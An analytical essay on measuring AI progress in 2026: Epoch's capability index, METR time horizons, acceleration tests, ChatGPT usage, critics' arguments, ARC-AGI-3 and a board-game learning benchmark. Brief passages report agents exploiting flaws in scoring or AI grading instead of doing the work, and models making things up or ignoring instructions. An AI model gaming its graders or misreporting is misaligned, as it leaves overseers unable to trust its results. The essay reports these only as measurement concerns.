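The reasoning trend uses only records up to June 2026, so later models are a fair test of it. The trend projects a score of 165.3 for September 3, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra first scored 166, less than a point above the projection.

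Claude Fable 5.2 was more of a surprise. For its release date, November 9, the line gives about 168, with a 90 percent range of roughly 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a score of 174, the top of that range, in Epoch's own newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. That is five points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain should take about four months, but this one took just over two.

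But GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 in Lee's account, and the model hadn't changed. Epoch had revised its method in the meantime, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explained. The new version gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues put the revision's effect on scores at only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. New benchmark results can also shift a score, so the revision may not account for all three of Astra's extra points.

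The trend line is therefore on the old scale, while Fable 5.2's score of 174 is on the new one. If that score includes the same three extra points, the comparable figure is about 171, which is above the line but well inside the expected range. Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point", and it does not establish a new acceleration.

The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100 percent, so Epoch's software enters 99.9 percent instead. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9 percent corresponds to a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent would correspond to 22 points. Tim H (2026) pointed out this weakness in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A model's other scores limit the effect of this choice, but fewer of them can do so as models approach perfect scores on more tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports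 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a test of advanced mathematics. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, so a model that scored 100 percent on every benchmark would get no ECI.

The choice of tests matters as well. Under the new method, Epoch gives a 99 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Astra five points below Fable 5.1 on the firm's own index, and level with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 99 percent reflects only uncertainty about ability as Epoch's benchmarks measure it, not the possibility that another reasonable set of benchmarks would reverse the order. Lee's breakdown probably explains some of the disagreement. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1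 had 167.

The two indexes give more similar results for November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2, with a score five points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives another reason to trust the rankings more than the rates. Zhu built a similar scale from benchmark scores to track what AI costs after allowing for its quality, then removed benchmarks suspected of including questions that models had seen during training. The order of the models barely changed, but the distances between them did, which shifted the estimated yearly fall in prices by about two-thirds of its original size. The ECI is a different scale, but its figure of 14 points a year also depends on the distances between models.

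### Ability measured in hours of human work

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in hours rather than abstract points. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Each AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR's staff look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

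METR then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the length of the task. In symbols, it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log H − log T)))

T is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the agent's time horizon, the value of T at which it has a 50% chance of success. The curve has the same form as the ECI's, but uses human working time instead of an estimated difficulty.

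A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

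In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table compares the old and new doubling times, and the last column converts the new ones into growth per year.

| Models released | Doubling time, original version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
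| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The figure since 2019 reuses the old estimates for the earliest models, which METR didn't retest. The horizon has grown exponentially in every row, but the rate depends heavily on the starting year and also on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes between the two versions, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Under version 1.1, GPT-5, released 29 months after GPT-4, could handle tasks about sixty times as long.

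On March 3, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. The January figures predate the correction, so they are best treated as approximate.

The ECI shows a similar rate of progress. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. This agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because the conversion is rough and both measures draw heavily on programming.

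METR's measure has also become saturated. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An agent's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs tasks on which the agent often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human times for just five of those and relies on estimates for the rest. An agent that completes nearly all of the tasks might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200, and its results would look much the same. Earlier horizon estimates were also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes in version 1.1, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

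Ge and colleagues' S-curve forecast diverges from METR's trend only after July 2026. METR rejects such curves for now, partly because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. But METR's current tasks can't show which forecast is right for models with time horizons longer than 16 hours.

### Whether progress has sped up

The shorter doubling times since 2023 and the steeper line for reasoning models both suggest an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this more carefully on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, t is time and the other letters are fitted constants.

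| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant rate of progress |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of rate, at a date chosen to fit the scores |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
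| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Gains that keep multiplying |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a finite date |

For METR's measure, which is already a logarithm, a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data more closely, so a good fit proves little. Epoch's researchers therefore judged the curves on models they had left out. They fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured how far its forecasts missed over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. They also tried other forecast lengths and prepared the data in four different ways, one of which filled in daily values between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress. Finally, they removed parts of the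 data to see whether a different curve would forecast best, and the broad conclusions held.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these measures, the most accurate forecasts came from fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump in measured ability and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

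The curve that forecast best had an advantage over the piecewise line, because the researchers had already sorted the models into reasoning and non-reasoning, while the piecewise line had to locate any break from the scores. The study also can't show that reasoning alone caused the change, since developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer during the same few months. Several other accelerating curves also forecast well, so Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate. The choice of curve matters more for predicting the future than for describing the past. Two straight lines and a hyperbola can fit the same few years about equally well, but the lines imply steady progress at the new rate, while the hyperbola implies infinite ability by a particular date.

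WeirdML was the exception, because models kept improving on it with no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line forecast their scores best. Epoch notes that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on this kind of setting. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could also have missed a real change.

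Epoch warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and a computer can check the answers, which suits them to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check, such as teaching a child to read. The WeirdML result strengthens this warning because WeirdML is also a programming test. If the exception is real, the acceleration may not extend even to all of programming.

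### No plateau, on these measures

The record on the ECI rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November. Excluding the three points that may come from the revised scale, the gain is about 8.5 points in five months, compared with six on the trend of 14 points a year. A slowdown could have begun too recently to show up, but a plateau that started by the summer would be very hard to reconcile with these scores. The scores are also some evidence against Ge and colleagues' forecast that growth would drop after July, although that forecast concerned METR's time horizons, for which the ECI is only indirect evidence.

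Ability could still have levelled off in skills that the benchmarks barely cover. The ECI combines results from existing tests, and tests are much easier to make when the questions have clear right answers. A high score is therefore weaker evidence about a model's tact or its judgment about which problem is worth solving.

The scores are even weaker evidence of usefulness. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people whose times set the human baseline had no background in the project. METR says an eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a new hire or freelancer than by someone who knows the job. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work was assessed as a whole rather than scored automatically.

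Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch tested six models on tasks that its staff actually do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models that rank highest on Epoch's own index, the ECI.

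## Why a more capable model can seem no better to its users

Most people never give a chatbot tasks as demanding as Epoch's. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) illustrates the model's improvement with a more typical question, in which a cyclist in San Francisco wants to ride to the beach after work without getting soaked. The older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, replies "Probably yes", discusses the rain, wind, temperature and mist, and recommends a light windbreaker. GPT-5.6 Sol says yes in a few lines and recommends a light wind layer. The new answer is better, mostly because it is quicker to read, but the cyclist would do the same thing after reading either one.

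### What people ask for

In 2025, OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming published a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. Nearly 80 percent of use was for practical guidance (such as tutoring and how-to advice), seeking information, or writing. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, guidance made up about 29 percent of messages, and tutoring alone about 10 percent. Programming, where new models have improved most visibly, made up 4.2 percent.

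*What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that work and non-work messages to ChatGPT were about equal in June 2024, but by July 2025 roughly 73 percent were non-work. People who used ChatGPT for work mostly wanted help with writing, and usually asked it to edit, critique or translate text they already had.

The pattern had changed only a little by the following summer. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), guidance, writing and information were still the leading uses. Outside work, people mostly asked questions. At work, they were more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task.

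### Ninety easy requests and ten hard ones

Suppose someone sends a chatbot 100 requests, 90 of them easy and 10 hard. The old model handles 98 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones, so the user gets 88.2 + 3 = 91.2 good answers. A new model doubles the success rate on hard requests to 60 percent and is no better at easy ones. The user now gets 88.2 + 6 = 94.2 good answers.

A benchmark made up only of hard tasks would show a doubling, while this user gets three more good answers in a hundred. A person with a different mix of requests would see a very different improvement from the same model:

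| User's requests | Good answers, old model | Good answers, new model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 91.2% | 94.2% | 3 points |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 64% | 79% | 15 points |
| 10% easy, 90% hard | 36.8% | 63.8% | 27 points |

A research mathematician might be in the bottom row and the retired teacher in the top one.

The user in the top row would also struggle to notice the gain. They would need to send about 600 requests to each model before the difference in success rates was twice its standard error, which would take more than a year per model at ten requests a week. If the doubling arrived over six releases instead of one, each release would add, on average, one good answer per 200 requests. Few people can still compare the old model with the new one after a year. NDTV reported that when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it planned to keep the previous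 one for only three more months, and only for paying subscribers.

Some improvements are hard to notice even when they affect many answers. OpenAI tested its models on financial, medical and legal questions that required factual detail. Responses with at least one factual error were about 68 percent less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI ran this test itself, but if the result is roughly right, the improvement is large. A wrong answer about a tax deadline looks much like a right one, so a user who doesn't check would not know that the new model had avoided a mistake.

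Eleanor Watson, an AI ethics engineer, says in Science Focus' *AI language bots tell us what to think* that the apparent plateau is "an illusion", because most people encounter AI only through chatbots. Watson compares chatbot updates to a car getting a sleeker paint job each year while engineers redesign the engine. This explains well why users misjudge progress in AI as a whole, but their own experience is not an illusion, since the user in the top row did get only three more good answers.

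### Weaker default models

Many people aren't using the best model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, only paying customers could use it, and everyone else later got a separate version, GPT-5.5 Instant. In August, free users got a Think button for harder questions and moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, which The Decoder, a technology site, described as OpenAI's weakest model. In September, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT users. A free user who read about Astra's results that week and opened ChatGPT would have been trying a different model.

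On ordinary questions, free users got most of the improvement in factual accuracy despite having a weaker default model. In OpenAI's test, responses with errors were 62 percent less common with Luna, the free default, than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68 percent less common with Sol. A test of hard reasoning might show a much wider gap between Luna and Sol.

People can also have access to a better model but not choose it. The Decoder points out that ChatGPT users largely ignored the menu for switching models, and doubts that a new slider with five levels of reasoning will help. A year earlier, OpenAI had tried to make choosing unnecessary with GPT-5.

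### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI promoted GPT-5 for weeks before releasing it on August 7, 2025. At a press briefing, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model a "major upgrade" and a "significant step along the path to A.G.I." (artificial general intelligence), Krietzberg reported in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*. An OpenAI researcher gave GPT-5 a two-paragraph request, and in less than a minute it produced what looked like a working web app.

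GPT-5 set a record on Epoch's index but disappointed people. John Licato, who runs an AI research lab at the University of South Florida, told Krietzberg that the model would be better than its predecessors, but not by as much as people expected from "the big version number". He thought GPT-4.2 would have been a more accurate name. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said improvements were slowing and called the gains in programming "low-hanging fruit".

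Many users complained instead that OpenAI had removed several older models from ChatGPT. Fast Company (2025) described confusion and anger among people who had grown attached to them. Some preferred the way GPT-4o behaved, which the ECI and METR's time horizon don't measure. OpenAI brought the model back and admitted that it had misjudged demand for it, The Decoder reported.

The largest change for most GPT-5 users was automatic model switching. Previously, they had to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model themselves (9to5Mac, 2025). GPT-5 used software called a router to send ordinary questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. The router broke for part of launch day, and Altman wrote the next day that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some people who formed their first impression that day probably got the fast model when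 their question needed the reasoning model.

Altman then revealed that less than 1 percent of free users had been using reasoning models on a typical day before GPT-5, according to figures Willison quoted. Within days of the launch, that share rose to 7 percent, and among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan it rose from 7 to 24 percent. So for many people, the main improvement in GPT-5 may have been a technique they had never tried, even though OpenAI had released its first reasoning models eleven months earlier.

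Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, and interest in their work surged after GPT-5's disappointing launch. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called this "strange" and asked how good people's evidence could have been if one product update changed their view of where AI was going. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against their position. They considered GPT-5 a success in one respect, because OpenAI had worked on making its product easier to use and many more people were using reasoning models.

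Their warning has held up well. Someone who concluded from GPT-5's reception that models had stopped improving would have missed the seven records set on Epoch's index in the following ten months. But a product's reception is still decent evidence of how people experience it. If users shrug at release after release for several years, we will learn quite a lot about whether the small-steps prediction is right, though little about the models' abilities.

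### How people received GPT-6

In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a longtime sceptic about language models, called GPT-6 Astra "pretty impressive" and noted several reports of a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He still expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where a computer can check the answer. Other specialists were less impressed. In reactions collected by the newsletter Latent Space, one person estimated that Astra was only 5 to 10 percent better for general use. That figure is a guess, but it is about the improvement that someone with mostly easy requests could expect.

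Alberto Romero accepted that Astra was a step change but predicted that its users would look out of the window three years later and see "the same people, the same green trees". Leigh Stark, a consumer technology reviewer, tried the model for a couple of days. In *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?*, Stark (2026) had little doubt that it was a big deal, but found that it worked much like earlier AI systems. It still made things up and sometimes ignored instructions.

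OpenAI presented the GPT-6 models differently to different audiences. It had launched Astra with near-perfect scores in advanced mathematics and computer security. In October, it showed ChatGPT users how the GPT-6 models could add pictures, charts and buttons to an answer (Wheatley, 2026, *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*). Examples included a clickable guide to the parts of a seven-speed bicycle and a plan for a lamb roast that recalculated the ingredients when the number of guests changed. None of these pleasant improvements requires a model that can solve research problems in mathematics.

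GPT-6.2 Astra had a worse reception in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback was negative, even though the model could solve extremely hard problems. The main complaint was that it often failed to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz wrote that people these days "feel like they mostly have enough artificial intelligence" and would now like some wisdom. Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Less than a week after the release, the company began giving paying users a version of the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol adjusted for everyday conversation, according to MacRumors (2026).

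This reaction came from people who post detailed feedback within days of a release. They tend to be heavy users with hard tasks, so easy requests don't explain it. Some users are right that a new model is no better, because a model can gain ability and become more annoying at the same time. This is especially likely if its developer trains it towards high scores and the scoring doesn't capture what people want.

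All of these are the opinions of reviewers and enthusiasts, who are a poor sample of a billion users.

### If most needs are already met

A sceptic could accept all of this and argue that it supports the small-steps prediction. If a chatbot already answers 94 of someone's 100 requests well, even a perfect model could improve only the other six. Once those are answered well too, added ability is worth nothing to this person. This argument holds as long as most people's questions are about recipes, homework and awkward emails.

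I think this is the best argument for the small-steps prediction, and it is correct as long as people keep making the same requests. The usage figures give it some support, since the same three categories led in both 2025 and 2026 while the models improved a great deal.

But those categories are broad. Practical guidance includes tutoring, which can mean one question about fractions or a year of exam preparation, so people may be asking for harder things without changing the shares much. The figures also leave out company accounts and the programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from the chatbot. If people take their hardest requests to another product, the requests left in the chatbot will seem no harder than before.

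People also choose their requests partly by what they think a chatbot can do. Suppose the user with 10 hard requests in a hundred discovers that the new model handles them fairly well, and starts sending 30. They now get good answers to 68.6 easy requests and 18 hard ones, up from three hard ones with the old model. But their overall success rate has fallen from 91.2 percent to 86.6 percent, so they may well feel that the chatbot has become less reliable.

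Some evidence suggests that requests do change in this way. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people were sending 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the number of tasks a person has ever tried can only go up, and newcomers would explore a chatbot even if the model never changed. The figures for images and other media are more convincing. OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and in the second quarter these requests were the fastest-growing use, reaching 7.8 percent of messages.

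More requests don't necessarily change anyone's life, and making pictures may be little more than a pastime. OpenAI's advertising for GPT-6 Astra featured errands that are harder for a sceptic to dismiss, such as finding a pediatrician, hunting for an apartment and booking an appointment at the driver's license office. Many people already have errands like these, but they had little reason to bring them to a chatbot that could only explain how to do them.

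## The argument that the current method will run out

The small-steps prediction doesn't have to rest on people's modest needs. Some critics think the models themselves will soon stop improving in the ways that matter. Their case goes roughly as follows:

1. Bigger pretraining runs bring smaller and smaller gains.
2. Reinforcement learning makes up for this mainly where a computer can check the answer.
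3. The models lack abilities that wider usefulness requires, above all the ability to learn from experience.
4. Nobody has a fix in sight.
5. New releases will therefore stay incremental.

Few people accept every part of this argument. In August 2025, Newport relied mostly on the claims about training. Thane Ruthenis defended nearly the whole case in *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Marcus, François Chollet (a co-founder of ARC Prize, which builds tests for AI) and Yann LeCun (formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) have put more weight on the abilities that models lack.

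The critics also disagree about what comes next. Newport advised readers to turn to other things. Ruthenis expects somebody to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and expects that, by default, it will kill everyone within a year.

### Shrinking gains from pretraining

Newport says more pretraining produced the big improvements of GPT-3 and GPT-4 but smaller gains after that, so companies turned to post-training instead from about the autumn of 2024. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, which makes a sedan somewhat faster but doesn't turn it into a sports car.

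Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a research conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on.

Adding computing also brings diminishing returns. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, estimated that a model's error in predicting text is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing used in training. Ten times the computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Cutting the error by another 11 percent requires another tenfold increase in computing.

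Ruthenis accepts scaling laws like this one but points out that they measure how well a model predicts text, not how useful it is. The newest evidence at the time was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Ruthenis found it only subtly better than GPT-4, particularly at writing, and predicted that GPT-5 would be an even smaller improvement. Epoch's index, however, put GPT-4.5 well ahead of the best model of a year earlier.

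In November 2024, Reuters, Bloomberg and other outlets reported that leading companies were getting disappointing results from their larger training runs. OpenAI had already released its first reasoning models, and in December it released the full version of o1, which scored about six points higher than o1-mini on Epoch's index. The reports were plausibly right about pretraining, but people who read them as a forecast for AI as a whole were proved wrong within weeks.

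Newport counted reasoning models as tuning, which could improve results on particular benchmarks but not produce large leaps in practical ability. That was a fair description of some 2025 releases, but it fits those of 2026 poorly. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by more than 20 points since GPT-5, and a reasoning model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Pretraining still seems to be improving models, too. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining as well as on reinforcement learning. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed a March 2025 prediction that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agent software would all keep working through 2028, and found that so far they had. Companies don't publish how much each of these contributes, so pretraining's share could well be shrinking, as Newport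 said, but that would matter much less than he thought.

Some people who expected a sudden leap also had to revise their views. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments that scaled-up reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that progress that year was about 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, even though companies had by then completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

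### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and nobody has a set of tests for a eulogy or for advice on whether to close a factory. A developer can have another model grade such work, but training then rewards whatever gets a high grade. Once the model learns to exploit flaws in the grading, a high grade no longer means the work is good. Ruthenis expected AI grading to bring a fixed amount of improvement and then no more.

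Ruthenis also made the stronger claim that language models can solve problems whose solutions appear in their training data, and close variants of those problems, but not much else. If so, reinforcement learning would produce tools that work reliably in fixed settings but fail outside them. *AI in 2025*, another long forum post, drew the milder conclusion that AI had become much more impressive over the year but not proportionally more useful, because the gains were mostly in things developers had trained for directly, such as coding and vision.

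Mathematics is a good test of the stronger claim. Ruthenis predicted that much longer reasoning wouldn't "solve" mathematics, and conceded that if it did, the post's other predictions might fail too. Mathematics hasn't been solved, but the Riemann hypothesis had no proof in anyone's training data, and a model limited to near copies of known proofs would hardly have helped with it. Ruthenis also forecast that reports of AI models innovating by themselves would prove misleading or cherry-picked. OpenAI's 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, are evidence against that forecast.

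The milder claim, that progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, held up much better in 2026. The year's most impressive results came from mathematics, the field where computers are best at checking answers. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had made a bet about ten tasks for AI. In September 2026, Marcus still knew of no AI that had done any of them.

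OpenAI and Google have published data on how long a task their models can complete in real, messier work inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these figures with time horizons projected from scores on Epoch's index. At an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At those ratios, a model projected to complete 40-hour tasks would complete real tasks of about an hour.

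METR's own tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the projections are shaky and the exact ratios don't deserve much weight. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew between June and October, though far more slowly than the projections did. Progress on hard-to-check work hasn't stopped, but it looks slow next to progress in mathematics, and that gap is probably the best-supported part of the critics' case.

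### Working out an unfamiliar game

The critics claim that language models lack something that more training of the same kind won't supply. According to *AGI Forecasting*, LeCun argues that even a cat can find its way around, form an internal model of how the world works, remember things and plan. A language model matches patterns in text, and on this view making it bigger won't give it an understanding of physical reality.

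Chollet thinks the missing ability is learning. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so a model that has only absorbed many skills in training doesn't qualify. In 2024, Chollet criticized the industry's fixation on language models, saying OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (reprinted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

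ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test this kind of learning. The model plays a series of simple two-dimensional games presented as text. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to try things, infer the goal from what changes, and then plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so a model that solves a game only after many wasted actions earns little credit. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent.

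The scores then rose very fast. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 5, and the November results come from ARC Prize, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
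| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. A game can take hundreds of moves, and a reasoning model thinks privately before each one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the standard setup threw this private reasoning away after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves.

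OpenAI let the model keep its private reasoning from move to move and, when the record grew too long, summarize it instead of losing the beginning. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

ARC Prize defended its standard setup by saying that every model should face the same conditions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was publishing both standard and adapted scores. ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard setup shows how models compare when each must decide for itself what to write down, while the adapted setup shows how a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The adapted score is closer to what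 a customer would get, but the standard score is better for comparing companies. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap to the software around Astra. This is partly right. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup, against 35.2 percent on the standard one. But GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in July and reached only 38.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the two tests used somewhat different games and software, but most of the rise from 38.3 to 99.9 percent must have come from the model.

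Astra also learned the games quickly. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Astra kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact shorthand that it devised as it played.

Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called the notes "extraordinarily vindicating". He added that nobody outside knows how robust the ability is. Chollet, one of the best-known critics of language models, changed his forecast for AGI because of a test that he had helped to create. Pixel Magazine reported that he brought the forecast forward and said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted.

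None of this answers LeCun's objection, because a grid of colored squares doesn't test understanding of the physical world. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once the test became famous. Because Astra's weights stay fixed, what it learns in one game doesn't carry over to the next.

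### Practice at a board game

A good employee is better at the job after six months than in the first week. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that people underrate how much of most jobs consists of skills particular to one company or situation, and that AI had no reliable way to learn them. At a dinner, Patel met a biologist who had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, since human workers are valuable precisely because nobody has to set up a special training program for each small part of the job.

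Epoch AI designed a benchmark, EBR-bench, to look for this kind of learning. Models play part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. This part has 21 scored objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through. In the current version of the benchmark, a model plays ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its result is the better of the last two. A model has to take notes to keep specific lessons from one playthrough to the next.

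Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) presented the first results on July 1. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at roughly the same level across 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player achieves. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but only because they started higher.

In Earthborne Rangers, a player's deck of cards also represents their health and remaining time. Damage, called fatigue, removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out.

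| Player | Cards lost to fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

In playthrough after playthrough, the models kept chasing objectives recklessly when they should have dealt with threats first. They also experimented little. Players build a deck before they start, and the best decks can score perhaps twice as much as the worst. Yet the models tried few of the 32 basic types, even though most of their playthroughs were for practice. Even when Epoch gave them an experienced player's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

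This was good evidence for the critics for about two months. Then GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card that let it skip much of the game's strategy, as Ou and Yen reported in Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026). The best of the people Epoch recruited for comparison used the same card, so this was legitimate play, but Epoch banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning.

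High scores alone don't show learning, because a model could start out good at the game. Epoch therefore also runs each model with only two playthroughs and no practice, and subtracts that score from its score with ten playthroughs. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other frontier models gained two or three.

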